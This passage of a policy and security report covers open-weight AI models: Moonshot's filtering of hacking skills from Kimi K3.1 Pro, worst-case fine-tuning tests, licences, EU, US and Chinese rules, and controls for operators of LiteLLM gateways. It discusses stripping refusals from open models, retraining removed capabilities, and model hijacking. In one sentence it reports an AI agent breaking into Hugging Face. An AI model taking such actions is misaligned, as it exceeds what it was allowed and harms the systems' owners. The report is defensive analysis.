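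In October 2026, Moonshot tried filtering on a far larger model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, removing material related to cyberattacks from the training data before release. Most of the scores below are from Constantin (2026), *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, and come from Moonshot's own test of exploiting real software flaws. The figure for GLM-5.3 comes from the Chinese technology site IT之家's report on the release of the weights, *月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重，登顶 Agent Arena 开源模型榜*.

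| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3, the predecessor | 33.3% |
| GLM-5.3 | 57.1% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81.0% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash | 85.7% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, trained without the removals | 90.5% |

In the test described in *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026), the model received a program's source code, the finished program and a short hint about a recently disclosed flaw, and had three attempts to turn the flaw into a working attack. The programs included the Linux kernel, with its usual protections switched on.

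K3.1 Pro scored 57.2 points higher than K3 without the filter and 47.7 points higher with it, so the filter removed about a sixth of the gain. That somewhat understates the filter's effect, because scores near the top of a test have little room to rise. The filter doubled the share of tasks the model could not solve, from 9.5% to 19%. But the released model still solved more than twice as many tasks as K3, and an attacker isn't limited to three attempts.

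Moonshot traced the skill to security-related text in the model's general training data and to security tasks among its reinforcement learning exercises. Maier concludes that nobody set out to teach the model to hack and that the skill came from training on broad coding data. That is a generous reading given the security tasks, but the model kept most of its skill when Moonshot removed them from training, which supports Maier's broader point.

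This result looks much weaker than the one for biology, but the filtering began later. O'Brien and colleagues filtered from the start of training. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the new model as K3 with far more post-training, so the filter could not remove what K3 had already learned. Filtering from the start might have a larger effect.

Filtering K3.1 Pro's training data would probably reduce its hacking ability much less than filtering reduced the biology models' knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works for precise facts, which a model can learn only from a small set of documents. It has worked poorly for general tendencies such as producing toxic text. Hacking involves some precise facts, but much of it is ordinary programming skill. A model that can find out why a program crashes is partway to exploiting the crash. A developer could filter out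 more of that skill only by making the model worse at coding, which is one of K3.1 Pro's main selling points.

The Indian Express' *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* quotes Moonshot's aim of not releasing weights that push the limits of what any model can do in hacking. The release met that standard, since Moonshot says K3.1 Pro trails closed models that had been public for at least three months. K3.1 Pro scored 74.7 on ExploitBench, a set of 41 tasks that the US standards agency NIST has also used, against 83.0 for Claude Fable 5.1, 91.0 for Claude Opus 5.5 and 100 for GPT-6 Astra. The gap is smaller on some measures. Colville's *Closing in on Mythos 5* puts the filtered model only a few points below Anthropic's Mythos 5 on a key test.

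This standard compares models' scores but doesn't account for access. An attacker using a closed model has to get past the model's refusals and the provider's monitoring, and may lose the account partway through the attack. No provider monitors an attacker's own copy of K3.1 Pro. An open-weight model can therefore be more useful to a criminal than a closed model that scores ten points higher.

A better defence of the release is that it added little to what criminals could already get. DeepSeek's open model scored higher than the released model on Moonshot's test. Ding and Anderson report in *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban* that, according to the security firm CrowdStrike, hackers used a DeepSeek model against organisations in 14 countries. One developer's restraint does little while another offers a stronger model, but such restraint may be spreading.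 Tencent also reduced the hacking ability of its Hy4 model before release, and Alibaba withheld the weights of its newest Qwen.

Moonshot deserves credit for publishing both scores. In 2025, O'Brien and colleagues found that several leading developers had mentioned filtering their data, but none had said precisely what they removed or how well the filtering worked.

### Testing the worst case before release

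The 81% describes the model as Moonshot released it, and others can train it further. OpenAI faced this problem before it published its gpt-oss models in August 2025. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace et al., 2025) describes how OpenAI trained gpt-oss, as an attacker might, to be as capable as possible in two dangerous fields. For biology, OpenAI gave the model web browsing and trained it on tasks related to creating threats. For hacking, it trained the model on capture-the-flag challenges, in which the solver breaks into a system prepared for practice.

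Even after this training, gpt-oss did worse than o3, a closed OpenAI model that the company had rated below its "High" risk level in both fields. It might be slightly more capable in biology than other open-weight models, but it did not advance the frontier of open-weight models by much. OpenAI says these findings contributed to its decision to release the model.

The advantage of this method is that it doesn't rely on any safeguard. The developer assumes that someone will remove the model's refusals and restore what the developer filtered out, and asks whether the release would still be acceptable. A well-funded laboratory can also push its own model's capabilities further than most attackers could.

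A developer's estimate of what attackers could do with its model is only a minimum, because someone else may find a better attack. O'Brien and colleagues say the same of their own attacks. The weights also stay public while tools improve, so an estimate from 2025 doesn't account for the agent software of 2026. A developer that wants to release its model has a motive not to test it too thoroughly, which is a reason to have outsiders repeat the test.

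Comparing a model with other open models also lets small increases in risk add up. If each release raises the best open model's score on a test of dangerous capabilities by 5 points, and each developer reasonably accepts the increase because it is small, ten releases raise the score by 50 points. A fixed limit avoids this problem, so OpenAI's comparison with its own risk level is the more important half of its test.

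By the same rough estimate, using Moonshot's figures, the filtered K3.1 Pro could match the unfiltered version's 90.5% if someone retrained it on the missing material. It could do better still, because Moonshot didn't train the unfiltered version to be as good at hacking as possible. Few people could attempt the retraining, since the full-precision weights take up about 5.6 terabytes, but a government or a large company could.

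Joint British and American tests of K3 showed that a strong open model may not need altering. According to The Decoder, AISI warned that the growing hacking ability of open models creates "a persistent and irreversible risk of misuse".

### What removable safeguards are worth

Safeguards may reduce harm even if people can remove them, because many would-be misusers are impulsive or unskilled and may give up after a refusal. Refusals also protect honest operators. Without any extra work, a company that runs the developer's original weights gets a model that refuses most plainly harmful requests from staff and customers.

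Refusals in a popular open model now offer almost no protection against deliberate misuse, though, because someone has usually removed them already and anyone can buy access to the modified model for a few dollars per million tokens. Filtering offers more protection because an attacker has to find expert data to reverse it, but someone could still publish the retrained model for others to use.

The size of the largest models offers some protection against misuse, because few people can run them themselves and hosting providers can watch for abuse. Attackers can get around this by installing a model in a company's hijacked cloud account.

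The case for releasing weights doesn't depend on safeguards lasting. Much of the research above required full access to the models, and O'Brien and colleagues released their models for others to attack. A company can have an open-weight model check confidential source code without sending the code to anyone. Moonshot argues that open weights let more organisations secure their software, including old systems that rarely get a security review.

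Open weights also help smaller developers compete. Scientific American's *China’s open AI strategy is changing the race* reports that Moonshot stopped taking new subscriptions three days after it unveiled K3 because demand had overwhelmed its computers. Publishing the weights let other companies run the model for customers Moonshot couldn't serve.

A model that finds flaws in a program helps defenders only if the owner fixes them and users install the fixes, and the benefit depends on how quickly they do so. An attacker with the same model needs only one unpatched flaw. Operators of LiteLLM were still running versions with known flaws months after the fixes came out.

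In the biology experiments, filtering barely reduced general ability, so a developer could leave out knowledge relevant to weapons and still offer nearly everything that users want from open weights. Filtering out hacking knowledge would also make a model less useful for defense, because a model needs much the same skill to audit a program as to attack it.

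## What licences, export rules and safety laws reach after release

In June 2026 a directive from the US Commerce Department led Anthropic to switch off two models for every customer. No government could switch off an open-weight model this way, because nobody can recall files that people have already downloaded. Rules can only apply to the developer before release, websites that host copies, or the operators who run the model.

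Removing a small model from websites does little to stop it spreading. When Meta's first LLaMA model leaked in March 2023, Meta sent takedown notices to sites that hosted it, but copies kept circulating on file-sharing networks. The largest models are harder to share. Few people have the storage to keep a copy of Kimi K3, so removing it from the main sites would stop most people from getting it, but would not affect a government or criminal group that had already saved the files.

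### Three licences and who can enforce them

A licence sets out what the developer allows people to do with the weights. These three are typical of the range.

| | Apache 2.0 (OpenAI's gpt-oss) | Llama 4 Community License (Meta) | Modified MIT (Moonshot's Kimi K2.5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who may use the model | Anyone | Companies with over 700 million monthly users at the release date need Meta's permission; companies based in the EU get no rights to the multimodal models | Anyone |
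| Forbidden uses | None | A long list, including weapons, malware and military work | None |
| Conditions on commercial products | Keep the licence notices | Display "Built with Llama" | Display the model's name if the product has over 100 million monthly users or $20 million in monthly revenue |
| Can the developer end the licence? | No, except for patent rights if the user sues over patents | Yes, if the user breaks the terms | The licence has no termination clause |

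Apache 2.0 allows anyone to remove a model's refusal behaviour and publish the modified version. OpenAI adds a short usage policy for gpt-oss that asks users to obey the law, which already applies to them.

Meta is the only one of the three developers that uses its licence to forbid misuse, and the ban has been hard to enforce. In November 2024 Reuters reported that researchers linked to the Chinese military had adapted an early Llama model for intelligence work. Meta said the use was unauthorised, but the company had no practical way to stop it.

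Only the developer can enforce its licence, normally by suing whoever broke it, and it is unlikely to learn of a breach when the model runs on a private server. Courts have also not settled whether copyright protects weights, which are calculated by a computer rather than written by a person. If it does not, the licence may bind only people who agreed to it, which may exclude someone who got the files from a friend.

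No court appears to have ruled against anyone for breaking an open-weight model's licence. The terms still influence companies with assets and a reputation to lose, though malware authors have no such reason to comply. The coding tool Cursor, for example, built its model Composer 2 on Kimi K2.5, according to Mint's *Chinese AI models powered SpaceX-owned Cursor*. SpaceX bought Cursor at an implied value of $60 billion, so Cursor very likely earns more than $20 million a month, the threshold above which Kimi's licence would require it to display Kimi's name unless it has a separate agreement with Moonshot.

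### The EU's duties for developers

The EU's AI Act applies to any developer that places a general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever the developer is based. The European Commission's *General FAQ* counts offering a model for download as placing it on the market. It generally treats a model as general-purpose if training took more than 10^23 floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps) and the model can produce language, images or video. Training a model with a billion parameters takes roughly that many operations, so the Act covers nearly every open-weight language model that companies use.

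The Act calls the developer a "provider" and an operator a "deployer". The developer's duties depend on the licence and on the model's power.

| Duty | Model without a qualifying open-source licence | Model with one | Any model with systemic risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical documentation for regulators | Yes | No | Yes |
| Information for companies that build on the model | Yes | No | Yes |
| A representative in the EU, if the developer is based elsewhere | Yes | No | Yes |
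| A policy on copyright | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A public summary of the training content | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Adversarial testing, risk reduction, incident reports and cybersecurity | No | No | Yes |

To qualify for the exemption, a developer has to publish the model's weights and information about its architecture and use, under a licence that lets people use, modify and distribute the model. A licence limited to research or non-commercial use does not qualify, according to the law firm Bryan Cave Leighton Paisner's *Racing towards the August 2025 EU AI Act compliance deadline*. A licence also does not qualify if the developer earns money from the model in certain indirect ways. Meta's licence would probably not qualify either, because it withholds rights from some companies.

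The exemption does not cover models with systemic risk, which the Act presumes once training takes more than 10^25 operations. The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting this condition, but may argue that its model is not capable enough to qualify. The Commission can also designate a model trained with less computation. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) cites an Epoch AI estimate that the largest Chinese training runs took about 2 × 10^25 operations. That is twice the threshold, so developers of the strongest open-weight models probably have the full set of duties, and the exemption mainly helps developers of smaller ones.

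Some of these duties are poorly suited to published weights. A developer must protect a systemic-risk model against theft, but this protection achieves nothing once anyone can download the weights. Testing and risk reduction are more useful because the developer can do both before release, when it can still decide not to publish.

The EU AI Act's duties for new models took effect on 2 August 2025, and the Commission gained the power to impose fines a year later. Models already on the market when the duties took effect have until 2 August 2027 to comply. This extension covers Meta's Llama 4, released in April 2025, but not OpenAI's gpt-oss, released on 5 August 2025. In July 2026 the EU amended the Act and postponed its rules for high-risk AI systems to December 2027 and August 2028. *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a mark-up of the new text by the law firm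 Osborne Clarke, shows that the open-source exemption and the 10^25 threshold did not change.

Fines can reach 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so a developer with €200 million in turnover could owe €15 million. The Commission can also restrict access to a model (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*) and, in extreme cases, have it withdrawn or recalled (*EU-Kommission*, 2026, in the trade publication etailment). Neither measure would reach copies of published weights that operators already have.

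The Commission's AI Office sent its first formal requests for information in August. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* gives the date as 24 August, and Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives it as 29 August. One set of requests asked about safety, including how developers monitor a model once it is available. A developer of open weights can answer that only for use through its own API. The other set went to more than 30 companies that had not published a summary of their training content, which they must do even if they release a model under an open-source licence. The recipients included Chinese companies, according to Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026), which also notes that a request does not establish a breach.

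Developers can show compliance with the EU AI Act by following a voluntary code of practice. Mistral, which publishes many of its weights, has signed it, along with OpenAI, Google and others. *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) reports that Meta has not. Meta must still comply with the Act, but has to prove it some other way.

### When a company that changes a model takes on the duties

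An operator that runs or lightly fine-tunes a downloaded model doesn't become its provider. The Commission would treat it as one only if it changed the model significantly, which usually means using more than a third of the computation that trained the original. Even then, the operator has to document only its own changes and the data it added. If the operator can't find out how much computation the original took, it can use a third of the systemic-risk threshold for a model of that class, according to the law firm Slaughter and May's *Long awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline*.

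Very few companies will come close to the threshold. A third of 2 × 10^25 is about 6.7 × 10^24 operations. The longest attack that O'Brien and colleagues ran on their filtered biology models used two H200 processors for 17 hours. Each processor can do at most about 10^15 operations a second, so the attack took at most 2 × 10^15 × 61,200, or about 1.2 × 10^20 operations, which is about 55,000 times less than the threshold. Even if a much larger model needed 100 times as much fine-tuning, the total would still be hundreds of times too small.

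This spares start-ups from paperwork each time they adapt a model, as the Commission intended. But computation is a poor measure of danger here, because someone can remove a model's safeguards for a few hundred dollars, publish the result, and take on none of the duties in the table. The guidelines are not binding, and the one-third test is only an indication, so the Commission could in principle treat a small but dangerous change as significant.

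When a company builds someone else's model into a product, the duties for the model usually stay with the original developer. PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines* describes an exception for developers that expressly exclude the EU market. The company that brings such a model into the EU then presumably takes on those duties, so an operator with European customers should check the licence for an EU exclusion.

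### State laws in the United States

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers developers that train a model with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the EU's threshold. When they release a new model, they must publish a report on its abilities, limits and intended uses. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a framework that explains how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks. The law's definition of release includes giving outsiders a model to copy or modify, so it covers open weights.

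After release, the developer has 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger. It must also protect employees who raise concerns. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation. The developer of an open-weight model may first learn of an incident from the news, because it lacks the logs that a developer hosting its own model can check. The framework must explain how the company secures its unreleased weights, but the law has no equivalent requirement for public weights.

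New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It requires frontier developers with more than $500 million in revenue to publish safety frameworks and report incidents within 72 hours, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation. A similar Illinois law, SB 315, also starts in 2027 and adds annual independent audits from 2028. An auditor could check whether a developer tested a model properly before publishing it, which is hard for a regulator to judge from the company's own framework.

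None of the three laws requires a developer to get permission before it publishes weights. They also don't cover most of the open-weight models that American companies run. According to ChinaTalk, no Chinese model released by 20 October 2026 had crossed the threshold of 10^26 operations, and the largest had used about a fifth of that. The laws don't cover operators either, because operators don't train frontier models, and fine-tuning a downloaded model takes a tiny fraction of the threshold computation.

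### China's draft export controls

On 16 October 2026 China's Ministry of Commerce proposed to add 40 technologies to its export-control list, 23 of them related to AI. For large models, the draft would require a licence to export the weights, the source code, and unpublished details of training and architecture. It applies to models that meet any one of three conditions:

- training took at least 10^26 operations
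- the model has at least 2 trillion parameters
- the model ranks in the world's top ten on some public measure, such as performance, usage or safety

The parameter limit matters most now. ChinaTalk counted four Chinese models above it, including Kimi K3, and expects other laboratories to cross it with their next releases. The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026) reports that Alibaba plans models of 5 to 10 trillion parameters. It also describes the limit as covering only models trained on "important data", a Chinese legal category for information that could harm national security if leaked. ChinaTalk and Shivam (2026), in *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem*, treat the size limit as a separate condition. Their reading is probably right, and it would make the rule much wider.

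The ministry has promised to exempt technology that is already public through open releases or academic papers. Other exports involving open-source AI would get automatic licences, so a company could go ahead once it had registered, according to the state-owned Global Times' *China's proposed AI tech export controls aim to ensure safety*. The exemption would not cover a new model, because its weights are not public until the developer publishes them. Future releases would depend on how freely the ministry grants the automatic licences.

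ChinaTalk points out that the draft rule gives laboratories a reason to publish large models before it becomes final. Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro, with 2.8 trillion parameters, on 4 November, 19 days after the draft appeared. The timing fits ChinaTalk's theory, but Moonshot had published its earlier models too. An interim rule already requires exporters to register in advance, mainly when they sell or license to foreign companies. It is unclear whether posting weights online counts.

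The consultation closed on 15 November. The controls would not cover use through websites and APIs, so a foreign customer could still call a restricted model on its developer's servers. But putting a restricted model on servers overseas would count as an export, which could delay its arrival at American or European hosting companies. An operator that already has the files could keep using them.

### Chinese models in American companies

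Some American lawmakers want to limit the Chinese models entering the United States, while the Chinese government is considering which exports to allow. In April 2026 two House committees, on homeland security and on competition with China, began to investigate how American companies use Chinese open-weight models. They first wrote to Airbnb and to Anysphere, the maker of Cursor (Jones, *House committees probe Cursor parent, Airbnb over Chinese AI*, 2026). In a July letter to DoorDash, the Republican chairmen, Andrew Garbarino and John Moolenaar, acknowledged that these models can be cheaper, easier to customise and an alternative to a few closed providers (House Homeland Security Committee, *Chairmen Garbarino, Moolenaar Continue Joint Investigation into Security Risks*, 2026).

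Their report came out on 20 November. Yeni Şafak's *Lawmakers urge ban on Chinese AI models in US systems* reports that Airbnb uses Alibaba's models in customer support and that DoorDash has approved several Chinese families. Cursor told the committees it would explore phasing out Chinese models because of geopolitical risk. Airbnb had said in July that it relied overwhelmingly on American models and ran its few Chinese ones only through approved American providers, according to Outlook India's *US Lawmakers Eye Curbs on Chinese AI as Tech Rivalry Deepens*.

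There is little evidence of security problems. The chairmen warn that risks will grow as the models improve and that ordinary tests may miss hidden functions. Uren (2026), in *China Is Winning The Open-Weight AI War*, replies that this is true of any AI system, wherever it comes from. He is right about hidden functions, though American tests did find an early DeepSeek model much easier to hijack than leading American ones. DoorDash treats the model's inputs, outputs and proposed actions as untrusted, checks files against cryptographic hashes, and accepts only safe file formats, and these precautions would make sense for a model from any country.

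Uren thinks the bigger risk is economic dependence. In August, 60% of the tokens that American customers sent through OpenRouter went to open-weight models, most of them Chinese. The committees found that American models can cost up to 30 times as much per token, though the 87% saving in Capgemini's survey implies a price ratio of about eight. Neither comparison includes the cost of self-hosting.

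The report's 12 recommendations include a ban on Chinese-developed models in federal systems and in work on federal contracts. The chairmen also want to bar the models from sensitive functions in critical infrastructure and stop companies from buying them with federal cybersecurity grants. An order made public in October had already banned DeepSeek from civilian agencies' systems.

A ban on using Chinese-developed models in federal contract work would bind operators directly, but it would be hard to apply without careful definitions. For example, a contractor might write federal software with Composer 2, an American product built on the Chinese model Kimi K2.5. Congress would have to decide whether Composer 2 counts as Chinese-developed. Contractors would also have to trace the origin of the models they use, which their suppliers may not disclose. VentureBeat's survey suggests that many could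 not do this today.

### Where federal policy stands

In July 2024 the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), part of the Commerce Department, advised against restricting open weights at that time, in a report President Biden had ordered the previous October. NTIA found too little evidence that open weights added enough risk beyond closed models and existing technology to justify restrictions. It recommended that the government collect evidence and be ready to act if the evidence came to justify restrictions.

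President Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI in January 2025. In May, the Commerce Department rescinded a rule from the last days of the Biden administration that would have controlled exports of the most powerful closed weights but exempted published weights. The AI Action Plan of July 2025 encouraged American developers to release open models.

No federal law now requires developers to get approval before publishing weights, and federal pressure falls mainly on Chinese models. The House report's recommendations are not binding. After an agent running on OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face in July, some lawmakers proposed requiring developers to be able to suspend or shut down a dangerous model. Soares does not say how the proposal would treat open weights. If it made no exception for them, developers could not comply after release, so the requirement would amount to a ban on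 publishing weights.

Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a Washington research institute, told CNBC that a general ban on using Chinese models could conflict with the First Amendment because the models are freely available online. Daniel Remler of the Center for a New American Security, another research institute, said officials may worry about hurting start-ups that depend on the models. Both consider purchasing rules, together with published findings on security risks, more workable. The government can enforce purchasing rules on companies it already pays.

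### Whether to limit models before release

One reason to set limits before release is that a mistake is permanent, as AISI warned about Kimi K3. A developer could learn more by offering a model through its own API for several months before publishing the weights. Moonshot waited 12 days with K3.1 Pro, which is too short to learn much about misuse.

Opponents answer that the relevant measure is marginal risk, the harm a release makes possible beyond what people could already do with other models, search engines and textbooks. NTIA used this test in 2024, and OpenAI used a version of it before releasing gpt-oss. The test is sound for a model that only matches its rivals, but less reassuring for one that is more capable than existing open models. The 2024 evidence also came from much weaker models. Kimi K3.1 Pro was much better at hacking than K3, which shows how much capability can increase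 in a single generation.

Another objection is that national limits only push users to foreign models. If the United States restricted its own open models, American companies would have even more reason to choose Qwen or Kimi, and criminals would lose nothing. For that reason, Uren's favourite proposal in the House report is a national programme to support American open-weight models. According to Mint, it would offer developers public computing power, shared tests and lawful access to frontier models for training. A purchasing ban without such a programme would put contractors at a disadvantage, because the best American open-weight model trails the best Chinese one by about 84 days on Raschka's measure.

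This objection is strong against one country's ban on publishing models, but much weaker against a duty to test them. A developer that has to measure its model's worst case before release can still publish a model that passes, so users have little reason to leave. The EU already requires such testing for the most powerful models, including foreign ones, though it may struggle to collect a fine from a company with no business in Europe.

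The objection also depends on foreign developers continuing to publish everything, which is less certain now that Alibaba, Moonshot and Tencent have shown restraint. China's commerce ministry justifies its draft controls partly by the danger that criminals could use AI to write malicious code. If the Chinese government applies the controls strictly, American limits would push fewer users to Chinese models. If it grants automatic licences to nearly everyone, limits that only American developers obey would mostly lead criminals to download Chinese models instead.

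## What the organisation running the model can control

Laws and licences mostly affect developers before a release, so operators have to deal with most later failures themselves. The table rates eight ordinary security controls against six failures described so far. "Prevented" means the control would probably have stopped the failure as it happened, "limited" means it would have reduced the harm, and "missed" means it would have made little difference.

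| Control | LiteLLM's published master key (May) | Keys written to logs (March) | Database flaw (April) | Malicious release (October) | Open model server | Malicious model file |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Private network, with a password on the inference server | Prevented | Missed | Prevented | Missed | Prevented | Missed |
| Narrow, short-lived keys with budgets | Limited | Limited | Limited | Limited | Missed | Limited |
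| Immediate revocation | Prevented | Limited | Limited | Limited | Missed | Limited |
| Separate secrets store | Prevented | Missed | Limited | Limited | Missed | Limited |
| Log redaction | Missed | Prevented | Missed | Missed | Missed | Missed |
| Exact versions and a delay before new ones | Missed | Missed | Missed; a long delay adds risk | Prevented | Missed | Limited |
| Limits on outgoing connections | Missed | Missed | Missed | Limited | Missed | Limited |
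| Fast patching | Missed | Limited | Prevented | Missed; instant updating adds risk | Missed | Missed |

These entries are judgements based on how each attack worked. Victims' accounts would be better evidence, but Martin (2026) reported on 26 October, in *Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users*, that no organisation had publicly confirmed a breach from that month's malicious release.

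None of the eight controls would have kept a malicious model file off the server. To keep one off, operators need the checks on file formats, templates and revisions.

### Networks, keys and revocation

A private network prevents more of these failures than any other control in the table. The inference server should accept connections only from the gateway, and the gateway only from the company's own network. Microsoft also recommends restricting access to the gateway's management functions and putting the gateway's database behind a private address. Because LiteLLM's admin page shares a port with the model API, an operator who must open the API to outsiders needs a reverse proxy that blocks the administrative paths.

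The inference server needs a password even on a private network, because an intruder who takes over one employee's laptop is then on that network too. Ollama has no password check and vLLM's key protects only some functions, so the operator has to add a login check to both using a reverse proxy.

Microsoft advises giving each team a virtual key with a spending limit instead of sharing the master key. Setting an expiry date on the virtual key also helps. The attacker in October used a master key that had been public for 136 days. A virtual key with a 30-day life would have stopped working 106 days earlier. Master keys don't expire, which is another reason to keep them out of applications' settings.

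Limits on a key work only if the gateway enforces them, and several LiteLLM flaws in 2026 let ordinary users exceed theirs. Check Point advises confirming that users with limited roles cannot exceed their permissions and removing unneeded accounts, according to Infosecurity Magazine. An operator can test this by trying an administrative action with an ordinary key after each upgrade.

After a break-in, an operator should revoke every credential the attacker may hold before creating new ones, even though this interrupts service. Aqua Security, the maker of Trivy, took several days to replace its credentials after a break-in it disclosed on 1 March. Help Net Security's *LiteLLM PyPI packages compromised in expanding TeamPCP supply chain attacks* (2026) quotes Aqua's explanation that the attacker could have used a token that still worked to steal the new secrets. Aqua thinks this may have led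 to the malicious Trivy release of 19 March, and so to the first malicious LiteLLM release.

Fear of that interruption is a common reason to delay cancelling an exposed key. Octopus Deploy, which sells deployment software, used to email customers when GitHub found one of their keys in a public repository. Prior announced in *Automatic API key invalidation coming in 2026* that the company would start cancelling such keys automatically and accept the disruption. Operators could do the same with virtual keys, cancelling an exposed key first and finding its owner afterwards.

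In October, an operator who heard about the malicious release the moment PyPI withdrew it had less than three hours to revoke credentials from the first infected machines before the attacker could begin testing them.

### Secrets stores, logs and outgoing connections

A secrets store keeps provider keys in a separate service, and the gateway fetches them when needed. The configuration file then contains only references to the keys, so accidentally publishing the file doesn't reveal them. A stolen copy of the gateway's database contains no provider keys either.

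The store is less useful once an attacker can run code on the gateway's machine, because that code can usually request the same keys. Some operators have the store copy its secrets into environment variables when the gateway starts, and the attackers read those variables in the break-in that Microsoft investigated. Microsoft recommends keeping provider keys out of environment variables. Even then, the store mainly helps against such an intruder by letting the operator see which keys the gateway requested and replace them in one place.

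The safest log setting records who called which model, when, and how many tokens they used, but not the text. Operators who need the text, for example to investigate misuse, should keep it in a separate store that few people can open and delete it after a fixed period. Redaction would have prevented the March leak only if it had also covered the extra copy of the request that some guardrails returned, which LiteLLM's code missed.

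A gateway needs to contact only its model services, database and logging tools, and Microsoft advises blocking all other addresses. In October the malware sent stolen data to a domain that resembled LiteLLM's, which no operator would have allowed. The attackers in Microsoft's case wrote code to try three different programs for sending data, but a firewall that checks the destination would have blocked all three.

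This control is much weaker on developers' laptops, which need the open web, and the October malware targeted laptops too. It also doesn't stop a thief from using a stolen provider key on another computer.

Operators can also watch for a gateway starting a command shell or downloading a program, since it needs to do neither to forward model requests. Microsoft calls this behaviour the earliest useful sign of the break-in. An alert on it would work even if the attacker used a flaw that nobody had reported yet.

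### When to install updates

Waiting before installing an update protects against malicious releases but delays fixes for known flaws. An organisation can test its update policy against five cases from LiteLLM's 2026 record, two of which were ordinary bugs.

| Event | What happened after the release | Install at once | Wait a day | Wait a week |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious versions, March | PyPI stopped installations after about 40 minutes | Infected | Safe | Safe |
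| Malicious version, October | LiteLLM removed the last copies after about two and a half hours | Infected | Safe | Safe |
| Fix for the database flaw, April | Sysdig recorded the first attack about a week later | Safe | Safe | Upgrade on the day of the attack |
| Caching bug, version 1.91.0, July | LiteLLM fixed it about six days later | Higher bills | Higher bills | Safe |
| Memory bug, version 1.100.0, September | LiteLLM fixed it about four days later | Possible crashes | Possible crashes | Safe |

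LiteLLM says the July bug stopped Claude Code from reusing cached prompts on one of Amazon's services, and the customers who reported it saw teams' daily spending rise two- to threefold. Requests still succeeded, so the higher bill was almost the only sign of the problem. The September bug occurred only when two other failures happened at the same time, but one customer's gateways crashed dozens of times, and one process grew to use 61 gigabytes of memory.

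A workable rule has four parts.

1. Install only exact versions, of LiteLLM and of every package it depends on, and check each file against a recorded checksum.
2. Install a routine release after seven days, if nobody has reported a problem with it.
3. When a release fixes a flaw that someone could exploit on this installation, install it once it is six hours old and before it is a day old. Check that the build record names the right repository, and try the release first on a machine that holds no real credentials.
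4. Until the fix is in place, close the route to the flaw by disconnecting the gateway from untrusted networks or using a workaround from the advisory.

Neither malicious release stayed available from official sources for as long as six hours. An operator following this rule would have avoided both and installed the April fix several days before the attack. The LMDeploy case also supports counting from the project's own notice rather than GitHub's global alert, because the first attack came only twelve and a half hours after that alert.

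VPNCentral's *Critical LiteLLM SQL injection flaw is already being exploited in the wild* reports that, according to GitHub's advisory on the April flaw, turning off the gateway's error logs would stop strangers from reaching the vulnerable query. An operator could apply this workaround within minutes and then upgrade within the day.

A day may be too long to wait on a gateway that strangers can reach. Attackers took an average of 23 days to exploit a flaw in 2025 and now take hours, according to Clark, who analysed the April attack (SC Media, *LiteLLM exploited within 36 hours of disclosure via SQL injection bug*). Jensen, Dholakia and Jaffer (2026) of LiteLLM write in *Introducing the LiteLLM Private Registry* that they now assume attacks follow releases rather than advisories. If they are right, even a six-hour wait carries some risk on such a gateway, and the fourth part of the rule matters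 more than the third. On a private gateway, waiting adds little risk.

The protection from waiting can depend on other people being infected first. In March, the malware came to light because a bug in it crashed a researcher's computer, and it might have stayed up longer if everyone had waited. In October, security firms spotted the malware within six minutes, too fast to have depended on victims noticing damage, so automated scanning probably found it. A well-hidden back door could still go undetected for more than seven days, so the limits on keys and outgoing connections remain necessary.

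To fix an exact version, operators should identify a container image by its checksum, because tags such as "latest" can be reassigned to a different image. Version 26.1 of pip, Python's package installer, added experimental support for a lock file, which lists every package to install, according to Bite Code's *What's up Python?* (2026).

PyPI now rejects new files for any release more than 14 days old, so an attacker can't add a malicious file to an old version that many people have pinned. Help Net Security's *PyPI hardens package security with new upload restrictions* (2026) reports that the proposal was revived after the March attack. An operator who waits only seven days before installing a release still needs the checksum, because someone with the project's credentials could add a file to that release for another week.

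**Private fixes.** LiteLLM's first trial of private fixes shows that operators also have to be reachable. On 6 October the company finished repairing a flaw that let strangers become administrators on gateways with an enterprise licence. It gave those customers the fix through a temporary private registry and published it on 27 October. Jensen and colleagues say that publication came a week later than planned because the company struggled to make sure every customer knew of the fix and had installed it. An operator with access to private fixes should give the vendor an address that several people read and treat each fix as urgent.

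The October malware appeared on the public registries in the middle of those three weeks but not in the private release, so customers who used the private release avoided both dangers.

### Filters in the path of a request

After the gateway has checked the caller's key, a guardrail can inspect the request before it reaches a model. It can also inspect the answer before the gateway returns it. The simplest guardrails search for patterns, such as card numbers or the typical format of an API key. Others use a guard model, a second AI model trained to detect text that is harmful or meant to manipulate the main model. For agents, the most valuable check is often on the tool call, because tool calls are how the model's output leads to actions.

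Checking answers is harder when the gateway streams them, passing on each word as the model produces it. The operator can either hold the answer back until the filter has checked all of it, or check it in pieces and risk showing the user the beginning of an answer that the filter later blocks.

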